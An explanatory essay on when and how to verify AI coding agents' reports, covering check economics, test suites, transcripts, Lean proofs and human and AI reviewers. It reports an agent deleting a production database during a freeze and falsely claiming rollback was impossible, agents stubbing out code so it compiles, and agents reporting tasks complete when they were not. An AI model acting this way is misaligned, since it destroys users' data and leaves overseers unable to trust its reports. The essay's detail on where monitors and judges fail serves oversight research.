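The least certain input is often *p*. The $40 check would break even at a loss of $816 if *p* were 7%, the lowest rate in the earlier table, and at $91 if it were 63%, the highest. At either rate, the check costs too much for a $50 error and is worth running for a $50,000 outage. A better estimate of *p* could change the decision only for losses between $91 and $816.

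*L* is harder to estimate when a few false reports cause most of the damage. If 99% of them cost $50 and 1% cost $50,000, the average is about $550, and more than 90% of it comes from the $50,000 reports. The $40 check would then cost slightly more than it saves. Its value also depends on whether it catches the faults behind the most expensive reports. A check that finds 70% of all faults but none of the disastrous ones would prevent very little loss.

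Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could put an organisation out of business. A hundred losses of $5,000 and one of $500,000 add up to the same amount, but a small company might survive the small losses but not the large one. Such a company could reasonably pay for more checking than the formula justifies.

People who skip a check may not bear the full loss. If an outage costs a software team $500 and its customers $49,500, a team that counts only its own loss will conclude that a $40 check isn't worthwhile. Once it includes the customers' loss, the check is worth many times its price.

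The number of changes doesn't by itself affect whether checking each one is worthwhile. Checking 10,000 documentation changes would cost $400,000 and, at $50 an error, save only $35,000. But when one error can spoil everything built on it, the relevant loss for each change is the loss from the whole program failing. If a program depends on 100 accepted changes, each with a 3.2% chance of being faulty, the chance that all of them are sound is less than 4%.

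False acceptances also matter more as good results become rare. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that generate possible discoveries, keep the ones a checker accepts and train on them. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of valid results and 1% of invalid ones, and half of everything the system generates is invalid. When 5% of the output is both valid and new, the system keeps nine new discoveries for each invalid result. When that share falls to 0.1%, it keeps more than five invalid results for each new discovery, even though the checker's accuracy hasn't changed. Training on the invalid results can then lead the system to produce more of them. This is a theoretical result about discovery, but an agent looking for the last few bugs in a program would face a similar problem.

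### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

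The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes, so reading that page would have cast doubt on the agent's claim. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the error.

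If Lemkin had accepted the agent's statement, he might have given up on data he could still recover. A report of failure can therefore need checking as much as a report of success. If the data was worth $100,000 and trying the rollback took $40 worth of time, the attempt was worth making as long as it had more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of working and could not make matters worse. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known then what he learned later.

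There were earlier signs that the agent's reports needed more checking. The Register quotes Lemkin's complaints that it had covered up bugs with fake data and lied about a test. But a check has to come before an irreversible action to prevent it. Checking the agent's final report could not have prevented the deletion, because the data was already gone by then.

### Limiting the damage instead

Replit responded mainly by reducing what a mistaken agent could destroy. The app had used a single database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach customers' records while experimenting. Replit began giving each app separate databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed these measures but noted that they did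 not enforce a freeze.

Such safeguards can be more cost-effective than more checking. Suppose, as before, that one report in ten is false and that accepting a false one costs $50,000. With no protection, the average loss is $5,000 per task. The $40 check lowers the average cost to $1,540, including the check.

Now suppose a backup system costs $5,000 to set up and covers 500 tasks, or $10 a task. When something goes wrong, restoring the data costs $500 and works 95% of the time. The average cost with the backup alone is about $308 per task, a fifth of the cost with the check alone. The backup costs less because it also helps with faults that a reviewer would miss.

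Using both the check and the backup brings the average cost down to about $139. The check still pays for itself because one restoration in 20 fails, which makes the average loss from each false report $2,975. If restoration always worked, that loss would be $500, below the $571 at which the check breaks even. The check would be unnecessary only if restoration worked more than 99.8% of the time. A team can't assume that rate for a backup it has never tried to restore, let alone one it knows about only because an agent said it exists.

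A backup also has to cover everything that might need restoring. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that, unlike Claude Code's, include connected databases as well as code and project files. Restoring a snapshot can still discard good work added since it was taken, so a backup helps less the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If an agent writes plausible but wrong figures into a database for a month, someone has to find the error before deciding which version to restore.

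Limiting the damage is therefore most likely to take less effort than more checking when faults show up quickly, recovery works reliably and one safeguard covers many tasks. It does little for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer's records to a stranger. Someone has to check those actions beforehand, or the agent should not have permission to take them.

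## What can tests, transcripts and formal proofs establish?

The $40 check in the earlier examples caught 70% of false reports, whatever they claimed. A real check may catch nearly all false claims of one sort and none of another. Tests, transcripts and formal proofs each suit some of an agent's four possible claims better than others:

| Claim | Tests | Transcript | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
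| The agent took certain steps | Little evidence | Usually settles it | No evidence |
| The task is complete | Only the parts that have tests | Often settles it, if read alongside the request and the final files | Only the parts in the specification |
| The result is correct | For the cases tried | Only as far as the recorded checks go | For every case in the specification |
| The change is safe | Only for dangers that someone wrote a test for | Can reveal a dangerous action but can't rule out harm | Only for dangers that the specification excludes |

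### Work that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with a full assessment of the same work. It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran the agent's code against the tests those programmers had written for their own solutions, without showing the agent the tests.

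The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand and found that the project could adopt none of them without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of those four still got the main function wrong. The agent had not written adequate tests for any of the four, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four usable, about a third of the time a person took to do a whole task.

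The tests were better at finding wrong code than at finding unusable code. They rejected 11 of the 12 changes in which the main function was wrong (92%), but only 11 of the 15 that weren't ready to use (73%). Problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed, so the tests gave almost no information about them. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects have higher standards than many software teams.

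METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a larger sample and better-placed reviewers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was repaired. As Epoch AI explains, the agent's solution then has to pass both the tests that failed before the original repair and the tests that already passed.

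METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have accepted between a third and a half of the 265 changes that had passed the tests. They objected to some because of poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

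Maintainers are also inconsistent. When METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore scored the AI models against 68% instead of 100%, and still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers usually can. It also helped them, because METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. Weak evidence suggests that the gap between tests and maintainers is widening. Scores based on tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores based on maintainers' decisions.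 When METR counted only models that had been the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

Tests can also pass because none of them covers the condition that matters. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on every copy of a database table, whether new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables whose keys already combined several columns, the code stopped before it reached the step that added the indexes.

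*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes code that tries to save data and returns "ok" whether or not the save worked. Such code passes any test in which saving works. Parris's scanner raised 0.435 serious warnings per file about this and related problems in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 files attributed to people. This is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because Parris designed the scanner and its warnings are not confirmed faults.

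### Sound work that fails its tests

A test can also reject a correct solution, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of the best models, partly because of how its tests were designed (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to the technology news site The Decoder (*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

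That amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every problem that OpenAI did not audit is sound. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. METR's maintainers found an even smaller share when they reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those problems.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI examined problems where failures were concentrated, and flawed tests cause failures. METR's sample included weaker models, whose work more often fails because it is wrong. As agents improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but flawed tests still reject correct work, so false rejections make up a growing share of failures. A failed test is therefore a reason to check what the test required before sending the work back.

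OpenAI's audit also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data, and a model that reproduces a published solution can pass without being able to solve a new problem. In 2025, METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on the internet. Ordinary work seldom has a published answer to copy, so an agent's record on public problems may overstate how well it will do on a company's private code.

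### A million lines of new code

The new version of Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, is one of the largest pieces of AI-written software that anyone has accepted on the basis of a test suite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who created Bun, has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

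About 64 agents at a time worked for 11 days in May 2026. Their code change added just over a million lines, far too many for one person to examine closely. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. Neither the old version nor the new one was written in TypeScript, the language of the tests, so the same tests could run against both. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests and made almost 1.4 million comparisons.

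Sumner adopted the change after the whole test suite had passed on six platforms across macOS, Linux and Windows. He first confirmed that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped. He had reason to check because, earlier in the project, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Other instances of Claude also reviewed each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code himself.

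Adopting the code was a separate step from releasing it. By 8 July, Sumner had counted 19 regressions, faults that the old version did not have, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, which checks that something is true while the program runs. In Zig, the code inside the assertion always ran. The Rust version omitted that code from the builds that users receive, so those builds lacked a step that Bun's development server needed. Debugging builds worked normally.

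Another regression occurred because an agent left a temporary value in place. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Even a test suite that makes a million comparisons can miss a limit that none of its test projects reaches.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the faults someone had noticed. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first full release in Rust on 20 August, six weeks after the count. The test suite had also missed faults before the translation. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

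The team kept checking with methods that don't depend on the test suite. One was fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Claude also did 11 rounds of security review.

The new version was also in real use before the full release. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim. The company Prisma tried the new version in its own hosting service and found that it behaved better than the previous release, but warned that much of the translated code still needed review.

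Bun's tests were unusually good evidence because people had built up the suite over years, so it did not reflect the agents' misunderstandings of the task. The goal was also simple to state, since the new program should do whatever the old one did. A team that asks an agent for a new feature has neither advantage. Someone has to write new tests, and if the agent writes them, they may contain the same mistakes as its code.

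### Tracing claims through the transcript

Passing tests show little about what an agent did or whether its report is accurate. To check this, a reviewer can split the report into separate factual claims and look in the transcript for the command, edit or output that supports each one. That evidence has to concern the same object, version and conditions as the claim.

Small mismatches can matter. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a repair and told the user that it was "already on that PR" (pull request). But the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the repair existed, so the merged code did not contain it. A reviewer who looked only for evidence of an upload would have accepted the claim.

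Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector, FaithDetector, that does this kind of tracing. It gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the complete report and only the part of the transcript that precedes it. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records and labels it faithful or unfaithful, citing its evidence. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of error they had found in earlier cases, such as overstated success and results credited to the wrong version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

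The researchers ran both methods on 419 reports. They scored them on 2,356 claims from 409 of those reports, leaving out claims that the human annotators couldn't settle. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
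| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of error into one score. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, which was 90.9% for FaithDetector. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flagged, which was 87.0%. The F1 score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 88.9%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores.

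Macro-F1 gives both groups equal weight, so the larger one doesn't dominate the result. Faithful claims outnumbered unfaithful ones by almost four to one, so a detector that never flagged anything would classify 79% of claims correctly. Its macro-F1 would be only 44%, because it would score zero on the unfaithful claims.

For someone deciding whether to accept a report, the unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses matter more than its average performance. About 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with 3.3% of those it let through. Even if each of the 63 misses was in a different report, no more than 15% of the reports would contain one. FaithDetector is therefore useful for choosing which reports a person should look at, but it would be a weak basis for approving something that could cause a large loss.

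FaithDetector could perform worse in practice. The claims that the annotators couldn't settle are probably harder than average, and the detector may make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. The comparison also doesn't show why FaithDetector did better. The information it had about common errors may have helped, but so may the instruction to go through the claims one at a time, since the plain request let the model stop after finding a few problems.

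A report can match the transcript perfectly even when the work is wrong. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, and they did, the report matches the transcript even if the tests missed a serious fault. A transcript also contains only what the agent's tools returned, so a forged confirmation will appear in it as a success. Yang and colleagues studied 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. They could not classify 56 of these because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. Checking a report against the transcript also assumes that nobody, including the agent, has altered the transcript.

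Agents could make tracing easier by stating in the report what each check covered. Yang and colleagues, for example, rewrite the report on the plugin that later hung. In their version, the agent reports that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that startup in the real program still has to be checked, so the user knows which test to run next.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof can cover inputs that no one chose to test. Bun was moved to Rust partly to gain a limited guarantee of this kind. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that could make certain memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, even if no test has triggered the error.

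The guarantee does not cover operations that the compiler cannot check, which programmers put in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for themselves. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a fault that came to light within two days of the merge. A function that needed the "unsafe" mark lacked it, so code that the compiler accepted as safe could still refer to memory that was no longer valid. The compiler had worked as designed, but it relied on the false assumption that the function was safe. According to *2026 W20* (2026), an unofficial digest of the project's changes, the team soon added Miri, a tool that checks for such faults as the code runs, and fixed several more.

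Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs, about mathematics or programs, that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of the author's reputation or how confidently an AI system reports that the proof is correct. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug.

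A recipient still has to confirm that the proof is complete. In Lean, an author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which stands for a missing proof, or add new axioms. Lean warns when a proof contains "sorry", and it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Running the checker and reading that list usually takes little effort, so a recipient rarely has a good reason to rely on an agent's statement that the proof passed.

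Lean can't establish whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean because Lean's conventions differ. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0 in Lean, because natural numbers can't be negative. The statement may also contain a condition that nothing can meet. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, for instance, because there are none.

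Specifications for software can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The engineer also needs to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

A formal proof lets an expert concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it instead of following a long argument step by step. This is usually much less work, but the expert has to know both the subject and Lean.

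Many programs have no complete specification to prove them correct against. For Bun, the nearest thing was the old program. A proof that the new version behaved identically for every input would have ruled out all 19 regressions, but it would also have guaranteed that the new version still had the 128 old bugs.

Mathematics is a better fit for formal proof because a theorem already has a precise statement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results without them could contain errors.

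The work needed to check a manuscript in the release therefore depends on whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, a mathematician can run the checker, look through the axioms and compare the formal statement with the theorem in the text. If it doesn't, a specialist has to follow the whole argument, or someone has to translate it into Lean. By 7 October, mathematicians had spent only a day with the manuscripts, far too little to confirm or refute most of them. They will also have to judge matters that Lean does not check, such as whether a result is new.

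## How much do human and AI reviewers catch?

A reviewer has to judge some questions that tests and proofs don't settle, such as whether a change does what the user wanted and whether it could cause trouble elsewhere. A record of a review shows that someone approved the change, but not whether they would have noticed a fault.

The share of faults that review stops depends on what share of faulty changes get reviewed and what share of their faults the reviewers find. A team that reviews half of its changes and finds 70% of the faults in those stops about 35% of all faults, more than a team that reviews every change but finds only 30%. Companies can count reviews from their records, but they rarely know what share of the faults their reviewers find.

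### Review coverage and depth

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of their pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, about the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

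Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half. The count alone doesn't show why. It could mean that people were reading less closely, that AI tools had already pointed out the obvious problems, or that the code needed fewer corrections.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects and found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who had examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes.

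Agents' changes get more independent review than people's do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Both views have some merit. The developer did not write the code and knows better than anyone what the request meant, but will probably still hold any mistaken assumption in the request while reviewing the code.

### A company that doubled its output

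*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

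The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up much of the difference with AI reviewers:

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
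| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of the pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after the change. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests was growing too. If the earlier figures also describe early 2025, the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds, so people did more substantive reviewing in total but spread it over far more code.

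Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient towards changes simply because AI wrote them. A study by He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

Despite the lighter reviewing, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. In the two weeks after their AI-written changes, developers did not follow up with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since a lot of badly broken code would probably have forced the company to undo more of it.

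Total harm can rise even when the revert rate stays flat. If 20 of 1,000 changes are reverts, the rate is 2%. If 62 of 3,100 changes are reverts, the rate is still 2%, but developers have undone about three times as much work. At this company, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests, which is how the share of reverts could fall while their number rose.

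The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one. If 4% of accepted changes are faulty and programmers revert a quarter of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share rose to 8% and programmers reverted only an eighth of those, the rate would still be 1%. Programmers could revert a smaller share if fewer of them understood the code well enough to recognise a fault or trace it to the change that caused it.

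He and colleagues had no independent count of faults, so their data can't show whether the human reviews had been useful. The reviews may have caught few faults in the first place, so that the company lost little by cutting them back. But the AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the new code may have contained fewer faults. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its developers' use of AI tools and many new projects.

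### What reviewers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and submissions that failed attention checks. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% read the code change and 53% tried to understand the approach behind it. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

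The methods respondents used most also take the most attention, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Of the respondents, 55% found large changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In addition, 41% said agents had often told them a task was complete when parts were missing or broken.

Careful code review doesn't cover everything an agent does, because some actions, such as deleting data or reading a password file, leave no trace in the code. Among the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

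The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. The data are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results don't support the idea that people automatically check more when the stakes are higher or when they know the dangers.

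Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. Of these practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change, while 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one.

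For AI-written code, 55.2% of reviewers said that working through the critical cases in their heads was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for code written by a person. They also put less weight on test coverage when the code came from an AI system. This is sensible when the agent wrote the tests too, but it makes each review slower and more dependent on the reviewer's knowledge.

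Rahman and colleagues put the two versions of each question on the same page, always with the human-written version first, which may have encouraged people to answer the two differently. They warn that their results describe what reviewers say rather than what reviewers do.

### What experiments show about human reviewers

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labeling code as AI-written changes how people read it. An eye tracker recorded where 32 software practitioners looked while they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and swapped the labels between participants, so any difference in reading came from the label and not the code.

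Participants spent more time looking at a passage when it carried the label, up to 60% more for complex code. But their eyes jumped about as far between points as before. Short jumps suggest detailed reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took longer without being more thorough. They had planted faults in the files but chose not to measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may still have helped.

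In an experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues came closer to measuring detection. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI system as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

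Other experiments have found that labels matter somewhat. In one with 28 participants, also in Rahman and colleagues' summary, programmers who knew that a language model had written the code did more of some kinds of checking and were better at finding and fixing its faults. Both results could be right, because people who have to repair code must find out what is wrong with it, while those who only have to approve it can stop when it looks right.

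Over-reliance can also begin before the review. In an older experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. They would have started any review of their own code with too much confidence in it.

Human reviewers also reject sound work. The maintainers in METR's study would have turned down about a third of the human-written changes their own projects had already adopted.

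None of this gives a reliable figure for *d*, the chance that a human reviewer notices a false report or a faulty change. A team could estimate *d* for its own reviewers by planting known faults among ordinary changes and counting how many they find, provided it removes any they miss before release. The team would need to plant a fair number of faults to get a precise estimate. If reviewers found 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

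### How many planted faults AI reviewers find

Researchers can run an AI reviewer on hundreds of changes at little cost, so its performance is easier to measure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which agents write scientific code and an AI reviewer decides whether to accept it. The system's developers planted 65 defects and added 69 sound changes for comparison. Forty-seven of the defects got past the earlier automatic checks and reached the reviewer.

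The developers tried eight models as reviewers. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects (66% to 98%) and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes (0% to 58%). The models named the defect in 295 of their 308 rejections of faulty changes.

The model that caught the most defects, gpt-5.6-sol, also rejected sound changes most often. The developers chose it anyway. Whether that was a good choice depends on how common faults are and how much harm a false alarm does. If 100 of 1,000 changes were faulty, a reviewer with the same rates would catch 98 of the faults but also reject about 520 sound changes, so more than four in five of its rejections would be mistakes.

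An alternative is a reviewer that catches only 66% of the faults but never raises a false alarm. If each false alarm costs $200 of needless work, the stricter reviewer is better only when a missed fault costs more than about $3,300. If another agent does the rework, a false alarm may cost much less than $200, which would lower the threshold. But if a person has to look into every rejection, people may soon stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously when it objects to half of the sound work.

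These rates come from one kind of code and from defects that the developers invented and planted. Those defects are definite mistakes in known places, unlike some real defects, such as a requirement that everybody forgot.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much a reviewer's chance of catching a fault depends on the type of fault. In one experiment, each of five short functions broke a rule of its field that the code didn't mention. For example, aircraft maintenance may be due after a certain number of flying hours or a certain number of flights, whichever comes first. The faulty function waited until both limits had passed. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule would find either version equally reasonable.

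AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these faults, depending on how obscure the rule was. They could spot a tax calculation that applied one flat rate, because the arithmetic looked suspicious. The percentages are very rough because there were only five functions, but a reviewer can't find a departure from a rule it doesn't know, however carefully it reads.

### AI judges and confident endings

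Planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. Advani tested AI judges on real failures from the customer-service runs described earlier. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, read the run records and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65. Even when the judges were given the full task specification, which the agents never had, the best scored only 0.63.

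The three judges that Advani compared appeared to take confident language as a sign of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave a run a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent ended by admitting failure than when it ended by announcing success, regardless of what had happened. An agent that reports a problem may therefore look worse to such a judge than one that hides it.

Confident wording explains at most part of the judges' errors. Hiding the agent's last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. In the AppWorld tests, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges did no better. There they seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success, even if none had changed anything.

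Advani also trained a simple program to spot false successes from the words and phrases in a run. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was about 0.83. Advani reports that by flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the difference because, based on the published rates, false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test but nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge would have found only about 21% of the false successes in its test if it could flag only 10% of the runs.

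The program still scores much higher on AUROC, which doesn't have this problem. But half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, because it had learned the vocabulary of a particular business more than the general signs of a false report.

The judge models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, which used a newer model, caught most false claims, but it only had to decide whether each claim matched the record, which is easier than deciding whether the whole task had succeeded.

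### Why a second reviewer may repeat the first one's errors

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 respondents in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of these respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and so had an interest in showing that review is a problem that needs solving.

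Of the respondents, 82% said developers in their organisation manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, though 58% said reviewers understand the intent of such code but not every detail. A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, according to 74%. Verifying flags protects against false alarms, but not against faults the AI reviewer did not flag.

Suppose that a reviewer catches 80 of every 100 faults. How much a second reviewer adds depends on which faults the two of them miss:

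| Second reviewer | Faults that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Catches 80%, and misses exactly the same faults | 20 |
| Catches 80%, and shares half of the first reviewer's blind spots | 11 |
| Catches 80%, with unrelated errors | 4 |
| Catches only 60%, with unrelated errors | 8 |

In the third row, neither reviewer can detect ten of the faults, perhaps because both lack the same knowledge, and their other misses are unrelated. Adding a third reviewer with the same gap would reduce the number of faults that every reviewer misses only from 11 to about 10, and adding more like it would never bring that number below 10. The weaker reviewer in the last row is more useful than the stronger one in the third row because its errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's.

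Two copies of a model learned from the same training data, so they are likely to find the same mistakes plausible. A reviewer that reads the author's explanation first may also accept the author's mistaken assumption, even if it runs on a different model. In *CyberDual* (2026), three AI reviewers missed mostly different planted flaws in one setting, but in another, the two from the same model family shared blind spots.

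Models from different makers can also share weaknesses. Advani found a preference for confident endings in judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Switching models won't help with an unwritten company rule either, since no model has access to it, but writing the rule down and giving it to the reviewer might.

### What improves detection

An AI reviewer might catch more if it starts with a fresh context, without seeing the author's reasoning, or if it runs on a different model, answers a narrower question or reviews a smaller change. All four measures are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

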